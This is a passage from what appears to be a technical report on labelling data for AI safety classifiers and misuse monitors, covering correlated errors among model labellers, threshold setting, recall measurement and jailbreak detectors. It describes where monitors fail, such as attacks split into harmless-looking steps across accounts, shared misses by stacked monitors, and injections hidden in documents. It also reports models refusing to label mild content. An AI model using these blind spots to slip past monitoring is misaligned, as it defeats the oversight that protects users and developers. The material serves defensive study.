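The 31% for gpt-oss-safeguard depends partly on where the false-positive limit was set. By default the model flagged 8.6% of safe responses, which was over the limit, so its threshold had to be raised. Reasoning models tend to give scores close to 0 or 1, so a stricter threshold discards many true cases along with the false ones.

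Reflection also ran this comparison itself, on its own benchmark and policy, with response labels from another panel of models. On four public sets of requests with their original labels, Iris averaged an F1 of 0.816, slightly below Shieldstral's 0.819. Iris scored higher than Shieldstral only after the researchers removed the 16% of requests whose published labels conflicted with Reflection's policy, as judged by two other models. At the example service, a 5% false-positive rate would mean 500,000 false alarms a day.

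Another difficulty is that when a model labels text according to a written policy, its score on a public dataset depends partly on how well the testers' policy matches the definition of harm behind the dataset's labels. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* tested gpt-oss-safeguard with the same broad policy on three public datasets whose labels follow different definitions of harm. The benchmark was made in partnership with Nvidia, which has its own models in the comparison.

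Ghosh and colleagues used model labels more narrowly, with a jury of three models deciding which responses were harmful. Their annotators had labelled whole conversations, so a safe refusal of a harmful request carried an "unsafe" label. Without the jury's labels, the classifier's average F1 fell from 0.787 to 0.653, and almost all of the loss was on responses. The researchers warn that such labels carry the models' own biases.

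### What a 1% error rate does when harm is rare

Suppose the example service uses a model to label all 10 million exchanges a day, with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The model marks 950 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges as harmful, along with 99,990 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its positive labels are correct. A classifier trained on these labels would mostly learn which harmless exchanges the labeller mislabels.

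One remedy is to have a second model check everything the first one flagged. If it has the same error rates but its errors are independent of the first model's, it confirms about 903 of the harmful exchanges and 1,000 of the harmless ones, which raises precision to 47%. If it makes exactly the same errors, it confirms all 100,940 flags and precision doesn't change.

Real models fall somewhere in between. When two labellers each have an error rate *q* and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of cases that both get wrong is

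*q*² + ρ · *q* · (1 − *q*).

With *q* at 1%, the first term is only 0.01%, so even a small correlation swamps it:

| Correlation between errors | Harmful exchanges flagged twice | Harmless exchanges flagged twice | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 903 | 1,000 | 47% |
| 0.21 | 912 | 21,800 | 4.0% |
| 0.60 | 931 | 60,400 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 950 | 99,990 | 0.9% |

### How often models share mistakes

The two middle rows use correlations that Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured between language models acting as judges. The models had to say which of two answers was better, and the researchers compared their choices with reference labels. Five open models, each prompted in two ways, made ten judges with an average error correlation of 0.21. The effective number of independent judges is

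*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) · ρ),

so ten judges supplied about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

Judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were more accurate on general questions but shared more of their errors. On pairs of answers chosen to test safety, their errors had a correlation of 0.60, so the three together provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly below their individual average of 71%. A mix of six leading models and five small open ones did better, reaching 71.3% by majority vote, the highest of any group on the safety pairs.

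These correlations come from choosing the better of two answers, so they may not carry over exactly to false alarms on ordinary traffic. Some of the shared "errors" may also be mistakes in the reference labels, because accurate judges will all disagree with a wrong label. But even if the correlation were 0.20 instead of 0.60, precision would still be only about 4%, as the table shows.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and more accurate models agreed on errors more often. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that 15 of 21 pairs of safety monitors missed the same harmful requests more often than they would if their errors were independent,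 so stacking monitors helped little at a fixed false-positive rate.

### Preference for the same model family

A labeller might also be too lenient towards text from its own family of models, which would matter to a developer who generates examples with one model and labels them with another from the same family. Kim and colleagues found cases in which judge models substantially overrated models from the same company. This could happen without any bias towards related models, because a judge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer.

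In safety work, judges' bias towards models from their own family looks small. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of it. *MHSafeEval* (2026) used one OpenAI model and one Google model to judge whether simulated counsellors' replies were harmful, and also found no sign of it. A larger problem was that the two judges agreed only 41% to 62% of the time, depending on the counsellor, which is close to a coin toss.

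*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) suggests that part of the self-preference bias reported elsewhere comes from judges' uncertainty on hard questions. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found real bias, mainly on questions that the judge itself answered badly, and longer reasoning before the verdict reduced it. Using a labeller from another model family is still an easy precaution, but it won't remove errors that models from different companies share.

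### Refusals to label

Safety training can make a model refuse to label hazardous text. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 refused 7.9% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%, while gpt-oss-safeguard-120b refused 0.5% and Grok 4.3 refused 0.2%. Many of these cases concerned fairly mild subjects, such as academic integrity and defamation, so refusal rates on weapons questions could be higher.

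Dropping the cases that a model refuses to label would probably remove some of the most dangerous examples from the dataset. Counting every refusal as a "harmful" label would also be wrong, because models refuse some harmless questions on alarming subjects. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) had a person label the 34 of 800 items that its judge declined. A developer with access to a model without refusal training can also use it to label refused cases. Anthropic uses such a model to generate examples.

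### Sending doubtful cases to people

In the third arrangement, people review only the cases the model is likely to get wrong, so the developer needs a way to find those cases. The model's score is a poor guide if nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1. The developer can instead use two models and send people the cases that the models label differently.

Shared errors make this method look better than it is. If the example service ran two labellers with independent errors over all its traffic, they would disagree on about 198,000 exchanges a day and both miss only 2 or 3 harmful ones. If their errors had a correlation of 0.60, they would disagree on 79,000, which would cut the reviewers' workload by more than half. But they would both miss 31 harmful exchanges, about twelve times as many, and no reviewer would see them.

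*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that, in general grading, language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper, specialised judge, so passing that judge's cases to them helped little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examines a method that finds errors by checking whether models contradict themselves. The method can catch some mistakes without human labels, but it misses shared errors that are internally consistent.

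*WildGuard* (2024) used GPT-4 to check human labels. After people had labelled the data, GPT-4 labelled the same items, and people inspected every mismatch. This cheaply catches annotators' slips, but it can't catch a mistake that both the annotator and GPT-4 made.

### What each judgement costs

WildGuard's annotators earned $4,305, including pay for qualification rounds, audits and bonuses. Its test set has about 1,725 items, so this is about $2.50 an item. Each item needs three labels (whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the model refused), so a finished label cost about $0.83, somewhat more than the $0.50 assumed for the example service.

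Language model verdicts cost far less than human labels. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge 600 short replies in several versions each, using two different grading prompts for one of the models. This produced at least 23,100 verdicts for under $10 in total, or less than $0.0005 each. At that price, the example service could label a whole day's traffic for about $4,300, compared with $5 million for human labels.

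It costs more to have a model reason from a policy than to get these short verdicts. In Reflection's tests, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b wrote an average of 875 tokens per item at its highest reasoning setting, while Shieldstral wrote one. But even at 100 times the price Zhou and colleagues paid, a careful verdict would cost under five cents.

The saving shrinks once people have to check the results. Reviewing the 100,940 exchanges that the single labeller flags each day would cost about $50,000, more than ten times as much as producing the labels. Using a good model on traffic that another classifier has already narrowed down is therefore much cheaper. The service's existing classifier flags 10,899 exchanges a day, 900 of them harmful. A labeller with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would keep 855 of the harmful exchanges and about 100 of the harmless ones, for a precision of 90%. This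 assumes the classifier and the labeller make independent errors, which is optimistic, because the harmless exchanges that the classifier wrongly flags are likely to be difficult for the labeller too.

### The labels people still have to supply

A developer needs some trusted labels to measure how accurate a labeller is and to check whether two labellers make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small trusted set for both purposes. They also used 100 labelled examples per dataset to choose between a simple majority vote and more elaborate ways of combining labellers' judgements. The simple vote won on all eight outside datasets, so the trusted set may be more useful for measuring errors than for finding a better way to combine judgements. The set also has to contain enough harmful cases, which a small random sample of traffic won't supply.

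Checking a language model's labels can take a lot of human work. Reflection compared its jury with people on 6,848 requests and responses, each judged by three annotators. Those 20,544 judgements would cost about $10,000 at $0.50 each, and far more in a field that needs experts. The comparison also can't show how many of the jury's disagreements with people were errors, because careful annotators disagree with one another about as often as they disagree with the jury.

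Someone also has to decide what the policy means where it is unclear, and a model's consistent labels can hide the fact that nobody has decided. The written reasoning from gpt-oss-safeguard can help reviewers find such gaps because it shows how the model interpreted a rule. But OpenAI warns that this reasoning may include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy supplied. Expert reviewers of *SafePyramid* removed the ambiguous cases they found from the benchmark, but a company that runs a classifier has to rule on such cases, add the rulings to the policy and relabel the examples they affect.

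## Labelling accounts and long sessions for misuse monitors

The labels discussed so far each cover a single prompt, answer or conversation. A misuse monitor needs labels for whole accounts or weeks of sessions. These are harder to get, because a reviewer can understand every message and still not know what the user was doing.

### Harmful patterns made of harmless messages

In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Anthropic's Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the page or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. In either case, "harmless" would be the right label for any single click.

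Some patterns of misuse appear only across accounts. *Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic system that summarises conversations and groups similar ones. One large group contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were being used together to abuse the service, and Anthropic removed them.

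A developer therefore has to decide what the label describes. An account may belong to a business that passes on requests from thousands of customers, so OpenAI lets such businesses tag each request with an identifier for the end user. Without the tag, one customer's attack could cause the whole business to be labelled harmful. One person may also have several accounts or use several companies' products. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious activity rarely stays on one platform and sometimes involves more than one AI model, so a company may be labelling only part of it.

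### Labelling evidence when intent is unknown

Biology has the same ambiguity as cybersecurity, since a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker can ask the same question about a virus. OpenAI's real-time biology monitor largely avoids having to guess which one is asking. In the system card for ChatGPT Agent, a 2025 product that carries out tasks on the web, OpenAI divides sensitive biology into three main categories:

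- help with weapons that is unlikely to have any legitimate use
- high-risk dual-use help, which would substantially assist someone in designing, modifying or spreading a self-replicating biological agent
- low-risk dual-use content, such as general scientific explanations

The high-risk category deliberately includes help that could be useful for vaccine research. A biologist can therefore label an answer without knowing who asked, but the monitor will block some legitimate researchers.

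The decision to ban an account depends much more on what the user was trying to do. OpenAI may act on dual-use requests when it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation. Investigators almost never observe intent directly, so they base the label "malicious" on evidence such as what the user asked for, the order of the requests, and what other sources reveal about the user. It makes sense to store that evidence and the reviewer's confidence with the label so that someone can revise it later.

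Even good evidence can mislead. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into two companies, extorted them, and claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to them. Proof of those rewards would have made the attacker's work look honest.

An uncertain finding can still be useful because OpenAI can respond without banning the account. It can monitor the account more closely, restrict what the model will do for it, or prompt the user to apply for verified access. Weak evidence may justify extra monitoring but not a ban. A developer who later trains a classifier on these decisions should therefore label monitored accounts differently from banned ones, since OpenAI may only have suspected them of misuse.

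### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

Investigators can't read all traffic, so automated systems have to narrow it first. ChatGPT Agent had an early form of OpenAI's two-tier monitor, in which a fast topic classifier for biology ran before a slower reasoning monitor. Automated systems and human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, also look for accounts to ban.

The table sets OpenAI's recall figures for this system beside the GPT-5.6 figures given earlier:

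| System | What it had to catch | Test examples | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, topic classifier | Anything about biology | Typical traffic with synthetic labels | 96.0% |
| ChatGPT Agent, reasoning monitor | High-risk or weapons-related biology | Difficult cases with labels from biology experts | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.6, both tiers together | High-risk biology | Borderline traffic, investigators' cases and synthetic examples | 94.8% |
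| GPT-5.6, both tiers together | High-risk cybersecurity | Borderline traffic, investigators' cases and synthetic examples | 80.6% |

The difficult cases for ChatGPT Agent included examples near the line between high and low risk and jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. The rise from 83.8% to 94.8% may therefore reflect an easier test as well as a better monitor.

The topic classifier's precision was 73.7%, so about a quarter of what it passed on had nothing to do with biology. These errors mostly waste computing. The reasoning monitor's precision was 64.7% on the difficult cases, and its errors matter more because they can block a legitimate answer. OpenAI accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous content.

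For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also reports recall separately for prompts and answers. In biology it was 87.7% for prompts and 89.7% for answers, both well below the overall figure, so each check apparently caught cases that the other missed. In cybersecurity it was 74.9% for prompts and 79.8% for answers, but only 80.6% for the two together. Checking the prompt seems to have added very little there, perhaps because the prompts that looked harmless were the ones with ambiguous answers.

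None of these figures measures the share of malicious accounts that OpenAI finds. That share could be higher. If a monitor catches 80% of harmful exchanges and its misses are independent, someone who makes five harmful requests has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of never being caught. But a jailbreak that worked once will probably work again, so the real chance is greater. The share could also be much lower if users split up their work. OpenAI warns in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* that a user can combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into a harmful whole. Even a monitor with perfect recall on single exchanges would miss this, because no single exchange is harmful.

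### From summaries to an investigator

Anthropic's hierarchical summaries are meant for this problem. A model first summarizes each interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, in a few hundred tokens that cover what the user wanted and what happened. A model then reads up to several hundred of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report that describes the overall pattern, rates the possible harm, and cites particular interactions as evidence.

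A reviewer reads the report and, if it seems to describe a violation, opens the cited interactions and a random sample of the user's other prompts. The reviewer uses the sample to check whether the model picked unrepresentative examples. The model's instructions list the harms that Anthropic expects, but the model is also instructed to flag others. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not specifically cover.

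Staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to judge harm. In an account with 300 interactions, a 2% failure rate would leave about six summaries with serious omissions. Those omissions hardly matter for a click farm, which repeats the same activity, but they could hide an attack in which only one request reveals the purpose.

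Clio analyses activity across many users rather than one user in depth. When Anthropic uses it to study ordinary usage, the system discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio, gives a group of fewer than 50 conversations as an example of one too small to keep. This step would remove a lone attacker from the results, so Anthropic skips it for safety investigations, along with a final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts. Staff review suspicious groups by hand, because Anthropic does not act against users on the basis of Clio's output alone.

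### Where confirmed labels come from

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators get their cases from detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. They work out what the user was doing, ban the accounts involved and use the findings to improve the classifiers.

Outside information can settle a case that the conversations leave open. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how a lead from WhatsApp started an investigation of a scam network in Cambodia. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes activity that matched security companies' published accounts of known hacking groups. In at least one instance, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages, which a reviewer could not have learned from the chats.

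Anthropic's September 2026 report shows how hard it can be to label a confirmed case correctly. Criminals who had broken into several companies stole keys that gave access to AI services, and one of them used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Labelling that account "malicious" would be wrong for the customer who owned the key, so the label needs start and end dates that limit it to those three weeks. Until somebody discovered the theft, the attacker's traffic would have looked like a legitimate customer's, and a developer training a classifier in the meantime could have included it in the training data as harmless.

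Confirmed cases are also unrepresentative. Anthropic chose the cases in its report because they were notable and new, and says they aren't typical misuse. In a separate study of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic included only those with enough detail for a thorough assessment. The other bans may have been equally justified, but a classifier would learn less from them about how attackers work.

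Appeals can correct some wrong bans, but they are a poor source of labels by themselves. Guilty users may appeal, and innocent users may switch to a competitor instead, so whether a user appeals doesn't establish whether the ban was right.

### Selective labels

Apart from those prompted by outside tips, nearly all these labels come from accounts a monitor had already flagged. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. An earlier decision determines which cases anybody checks, so the labels can't show where that decision was wrong.

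Suppose the example service has 1 million accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Sixty of these make openly harmful requests, and 40 divide harmful work into steps that look harmless. The monitor is good at finding only the open kind:

| Type of account | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Harmful in small steps | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Harmless | 144 | 999,756 | 999,900 |
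| Total | 200 | 999,800 | 1,000,000 |

Investigators check all 200 flagged accounts and correctly confirm 56 as malicious. The monitor flagged every malicious account now in the service's records, but its true recall is 56%. Accounts that work in small steps make up 40% of the malicious accounts but less than 4% of the confirmed ones.

Retraining can make this worse. If the service labels every unflagged account "harmless", 38 of the small-step accounts will enter the training data as "harmless" and only 2 as "malicious". The new monitor may learn not to flag small-step accounts, and the next round of investigations would then find none.

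As with single exchanges, a random sample can find what the monitor misses, but investigating a whole account costs far more than reviewing one exchange. Only 44 of the 999,800 unflagged accounts are malicious, or about 1 in 22,700. If an investigation takes half an hour and costs $50, finding one missed account would cost about $1.1 million on average. Investigators would also have to read the private conversations of more than 22,000 innocent people. Sumers and colleagues cite privacy and the scale of traffic as reasons people don't usually review what classifiers leave unflagged.

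The service could instead draw its random sample from a smaller pool. Suppose a topic filter passes 20,000 accounts, including all 200 flagged ones and 33 of the 44 malicious ones that the monitor missed. One in 600 of the pool's unflagged accounts would be malicious, and finding one would cost about $30,000. The sampling would still expose hundreds of innocent users to review for each malicious account found, and it couldn't find the 11 that the filter excluded. But it would give the service some examples of the small-step kind, and because each account's odds of selection are known, the sample could also help estimate the monitor's recall.

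A model can do the first reading, which costs less and exposes private text to fewer people. Anthropic had Claude rate a random sample of conversations for signs of concern, then used Clio to compare the average rating in each group with the share that its classifiers had flagged. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The disagreements showed that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material, and that they wrongly flagged résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

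The main limit of this comparison, apart from any mistakes that Claude and the classifiers shared, is that Claude rated conversations one at a time. In the example above, Claude might have found the 6 openly harmful accounts that the monitor missed, but probably few of the 38 that worked in small steps. To find those, the service would have to sample whole accounts and summarise their histories. Anthropic also excludes some customers from such analysis, including trusted organisations whose contracts forbid it to retain their data, so no sample of this kind covers all traffic.

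### Verified access for professionals

Some facts about a user aren't in the text, such as whether they really work on a hospital's security team, but a company can ask for that information. OpenAI, for example, runs verified-access programmes for cybersecurity and biology, in which it checks people's identities or reviews an organisation and its intended use of the model.

What OpenAI allows depends heavily on this information. Under ordinary access, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of test requests to write code proving that a software flaw was exploitable. Under Daybreak Blue, a form of access for verified defenders, it completed 92%. For requests to simulate attacks for authorised testing, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

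Verification also provides some evidence about the users who remain unverified. Suppose 1,000 accounts ask similar security questions and 10 belong to attackers. If 800 of the honest users become verified and none of the attackers do, the share of attackers among the rest rises from 1% to 5%. Investigators then have only 200 accounts to consider, but 19 in 20 of those still belong to innocent users, who may be students, independent researchers or people who don't want to hand over identity documents. A developer therefore can't use "unverified" as a label for "malicious".

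A verified user can also misuse their access or lose control of their account. The threats OpenAI plans for include compromised trusted identities and use outside the approved scope, and the stolen key in Anthropic's report shows how an attacker can benefit from a customer's good standing. OpenAI therefore requires stronger account security from individual members, continues to monitor them and still blocks the most dangerous help. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a test that extended beyond the programme's intended uses.

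Misuse monitors need separate labels for verified accounts. Requests that would be alarming from other accounts are normal from these, so an intruder is harder to notice. Reviewers have to judge whether the activity fits the work the company approved, which they can do only if the company recorded that work in enough detail when it granted access.

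## Setting the threshold and testing with few true cases

A classifier gives each exchange or whole account a score, and the developer has to choose the threshold for flagging it. Choosing the threshold requires only harmless examples, which are plentiful. Finding out how many harmful cases score below the threshold is much harder.

### Choosing a threshold from benign examples

The developer first chooses an acceptable false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. It then scores benign examples that it did not use in training and sets the threshold so that 0.1% of them, or ten out of 10,000, score above it.

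This obvious method breaks its own limit about half the time, because the highest scores in a sample depend on luck. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated it 1,000 times with a limit of 5%, and only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true false-positive rate within the limit. They recommend a stricter threshold that takes luck into account. If *m* of *n* benign examples score above the threshold, the chance that the true rate exceeds the limit α is at most

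Σⱼ C(*n*, *j*) · αʲ · (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over *j* from 0 to *m*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* items from *n*. For 10,000 examples and a limit of 0.1%, leaving ten above the threshold gives a 58% chance of breaking the limit. Leaving four gives a 3% chance. The stricter threshold costs some recall, but less as the sample grows: with 100,000 examples the developer can leave 83 above it and still be 95% sure of staying within the limit. The method needs at least 2,995 benign examples for a limit of 0.1%. With fewer, even a threshold equal to the highest score in the sample may be too low.

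Hardly any of these examples need a label. If the example service takes 100,000 random exchanges, about 10 of them will be harmful. Reviewers can start at the highest score and work down to the 84th benign exchange, whose score becomes the threshold. This requires reading fewer than 100 exchanges and costs under $50.

All this assumes that the benign examples and the future traffic come from the same distribution. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) shows how thresholds can fail when they don't, using detectors of prompt injection (text meant to make a model follow an outsider's instructions). Each threshold allowed 1% false positives on one source of benign text. One detector missed 14% of the attacks in a jailbreak dataset when the threshold was set on that dataset's own benign prompts, but 58% and 95% with thresholds set on two other sources. Setting a new threshold did not always help. On two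 sets of attacks hidden in documents, the same detector missed at least 98% of attacks even with a threshold set on harmless documents, because those documents scored so high.

*SpecGuard* (2026), which describes a detector for hidden triggers planted in a model, found a milder version of the problem. The detector's scores for clean prompts differed between chat, mathematics, code and summarisation, but the average score for triggered prompts was far outside all four ranges. In that case, the developer only has to reset the threshold using representative traffic.

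### Why precision is cheap to measure and recall is not

Precision follows from three numbers. If π is the base rate, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, then

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

For the example service, this gives the 8% precision found earlier, with 900 true flags and about 10,000 false ones a day. Halving the false-positive rate would raise precision to 15%, while increasing recall to 100% would raise it only to 9%.

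*The First Positive* (2022) gives a medical example in which recall has just as little effect on precision. The condition affects one person in 250,000, and the test wrongly flags one healthy person in 13,000. Lowering the test's recall from 100% to 90% reduces its precision only from 4.9% to 4.5%.

The service can also measure precision directly by labelling a random sample of what it flags. For $250, reviewers could label 500 flagged exchanges, enough to estimate precision to within about 2.4 percentage points. Reviewers need enough context to label the exchanges accurately. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examined 50 posts that Bluesky had labelled but most annotators considered safe. Some were replies that the annotators had read without the surrounding conversation, so Bluesky may have labelled a few of them correctly.

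Recall also depends on the cases the classifier misses. The example service can use its flagged sample to estimate the 900 cases it catches, but the 100 it misses make up only about 1 in 100,000 of its unflagged exchanges. Reviewers would have to label about a million randomly chosen unflagged exchanges to find ten of them, at a cost of $500,000. Even with those ten, the sample would be so small that recall could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 95%.

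Published recall figures sometimes rest on very few true cases. Annotators found ten posts in a random sample from Bluesky that were harmful in ways the platform's automated labels are supposed to cover. The system had labelled six of them, a recall of 60%, but with only ten cases the true recall could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) estimates that 100 confirmed cases would measure a recall of around 85% to within 8.5 percentage points, and warns that finding those cases may be the main difficulty when they are rare.

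A developer can get 100 harmful examples more cheaply from red-teamers or a generator, but would then be measuring recall on those examples, not on traffic. Harmful cases that the classifier itself found are worse for this, because the selective labels problem will make recall on them look close to perfect.

### What it means to find no misses

Suppose reviewers label 10,000 random unflagged exchanges and find nothing harmful. By the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in *n* trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of this rule for operations that have so far had no complications.

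The rule estimates the highest rate *p* at which seeing no events in *n* trials would still be plausible. The chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*. The same equation gives the minimum of 2,995 benign examples for a limit of 0.1%.

For the service, 3 in 10,000 means that up to about 3,000 unflagged exchanges could be harmful each day. Since it catches 900, its recall could be as low as 23%. A clean sample of 10,000 is therefore weak evidence that recall is high. To be confident that recall was at least 90%, the service would need a clean sample of about 300,000, which would cost $150,000. A classifier with exactly 90% recall would pass that test only one time in twenty, because a sample of that size would contain three misses on average.

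The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that reviewers would recognise a harmful exchange if they read one. Independence is a problem when the trials are known attacks. If a classifier catches 60 out of 60 attacks from one family, its recall on that family seems to be at least 95%. But if the 60 attacks are rewordings of a single prompt, they are closer to one trial than to 60.

### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

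Misses are probably more common just below the threshold than among exchanges with very low scores, so it makes sense to look there first. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this for platforms that must report their accuracy under EU law. The platform sorts unflagged items into bands by score, people label a random sample from each band, and the platform weights each label by the number of items it represents. Because people make the final decisions, a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but leaves it unbiased, meaning right on average over many samples.

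Suppose that the example service has $15,000, enough to buy 30,000 labels, and that 80 of its 100 misses are among the 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged exchanges.

| Band of unflagged exchanges | Size | Actual misses | Labels | Misses found | Each one stands for | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 100,000 | 80 | 20,000 | 16 | 5 | 80 |
| All the rest | 9,889,101 | 20 | 10,000 | 0 | 989 | 0 |

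The service would estimate 80 misses and a recall of 92%, which is close to the truth. If it had labelled 30,000 unflagged exchanges at random, it would probably have found no misses.

But by the rule of three, the lower band could contain almost 3,000 more. About one time in fifty, reviewers would find a miss there, which would count as 989 misses and lower estimated recall to 46%. The estimate is unbiased only because these rare large errors balance the many small ones. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* suggests that bands with very little harm need few labels. This is sound when harm is fairly common, but the example service's lower band is so large that a tiny uncertainty about its rate of harm affects the recall estimate more than all the labels near the threshold.

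The method works well in less extreme conditions. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tests it on a tool that finds paragraphs about wages. Across 1,000 repeated samples, the spread of the recall estimates was 0.014 when each sample took 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands, compared with 0.034 for random sampling.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026), a paper from Amazon, describes a method that also samples likely errors more often within each band. An item picked at ten times the ordinary rate then counts a tenth as much. On handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong about 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way gave a mean squared error about one ninth of that from random sampling. In another test, favouring likely errors without bands did slightly worse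 than random sampling, and adding the bands made it 1.65 times as efficient. The combination sometimes does worse than the simpler methods, especially when the scores predict errors poorly. Every item must also have some chance of selection. The rarest errors in these tests affected 0.44% of cases, over 400 times the rate of misses among the example service's unflagged exchanges.

### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

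A language model can label everything the service flags in a day for a few dollars, but some of its labels will be wrong. Prediction-powered inference uses a small human sample to estimate how far off the model is and corrects for it. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the estimate as

θ = (λ/*U*) · Σ *g* + (1/*L*) · Σ (*z* − λ*g*),

where *g* is the model's label and *z* the human label, both 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The first sum covers *U* items that only the model has labelled and the second covers *L* items that both have. The weight λ sets how much the model's labels count. At λ = 1 the estimate is the model's average plus the average amount by which people differ from it, and at λ = 0 it ignores the model.

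Of the 10,899 exchanges that the service flags, a model with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would mark 955, or 8.8%, as harmful. If people label a random 500 of these exchanges and mark 40 as harmful, while the model marks 43 of the same 500, the human rate is 0.6 points lower than the model's. The corrected estimate of precision is therefore 8.2%. Its margin of error is about 1 point, compared with 2.4 points for the 500 human labels alone. Reaching the same margin without the model would take about 2,850 human labels.

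*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and showed that its confidence intervals are valid however good or bad the model is. More accurate predictions make the intervals narrower. The method still requires that the human-labelled items represent the rest and that their labels are correct.

The method hardly helps with recall. Applied to the unflagged exchanges, the same model would mark 95 of the 100 misses as harmful, along with about 100,000 harmless exchanges. The number of wrong marks is much harder to estimate precisely than the number of misses. With the model's marks at full weight, the estimate would have about 1,000 times the variance of one made from the same human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) reduces this problem by choosing the weight, λ, from the data. Here λ would be close to zero, so the service would be relying almost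 entirely on its human labels.

The model's labels could still help decide which exchanges people read. If the model's errors were independent of the classifier's, an upper band made up of the exchanges the model marks would be better than one based on the classifier's scores, because it would contain 95 of the misses instead of 80.

Letting a model choose what to label can produce confidence intervals that miss the true rate too often. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *Pro-Active Inference*, using 142,404 credit-card transactions, of which only 223 were fraudulent. They repeatedly labelled about 2.5% of the data and computed 95% confidence intervals for the fraud rate, which should contain the true rate 95% of the time. The intervals contained it 92% of the time with random sampling, with or without prediction-powered inference, but only 63% to 82% of the time with three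 methods that used the model to choose what to label.

The intervals were probably unreliable here because of 39 frauds that the model had scored as less than 1% likely. The guided methods seldom picked them, and a sample without any of them gives an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow. The developer can't tell from the sample that this has happened. On seven other datasets, where positives were more common, the intervals from all the methods were about as reliable as they should be. Fraud in this dataset was still about 15 times as common as harm at the example service.

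### Four detectors on real users' prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues tested what these problems do to jailbreak detectors that read a model's internals. They chose four:

- MTK, which tracks whether a prompt's internal representation lies nearer to stored benign or malicious examples as it passes through the model's layers
- GradSafe, which compares the changes that training on a prompt would make to the model with those for known safe and unsafe prompts
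- HiddenDetect, which looks for internal signals related to refusal
- a linear probe trained on MTK's 800 benign and 800 malicious examples

As a baseline, they added a filter that uses only perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is. They ran everything on four open chat models and twelve published families of jailbreaks.

They first set thresholds to give a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On real users' prompts from ToxicChat, the same thresholds gave MTK false-positive rates of 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model. On WildChat, the rate was above 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

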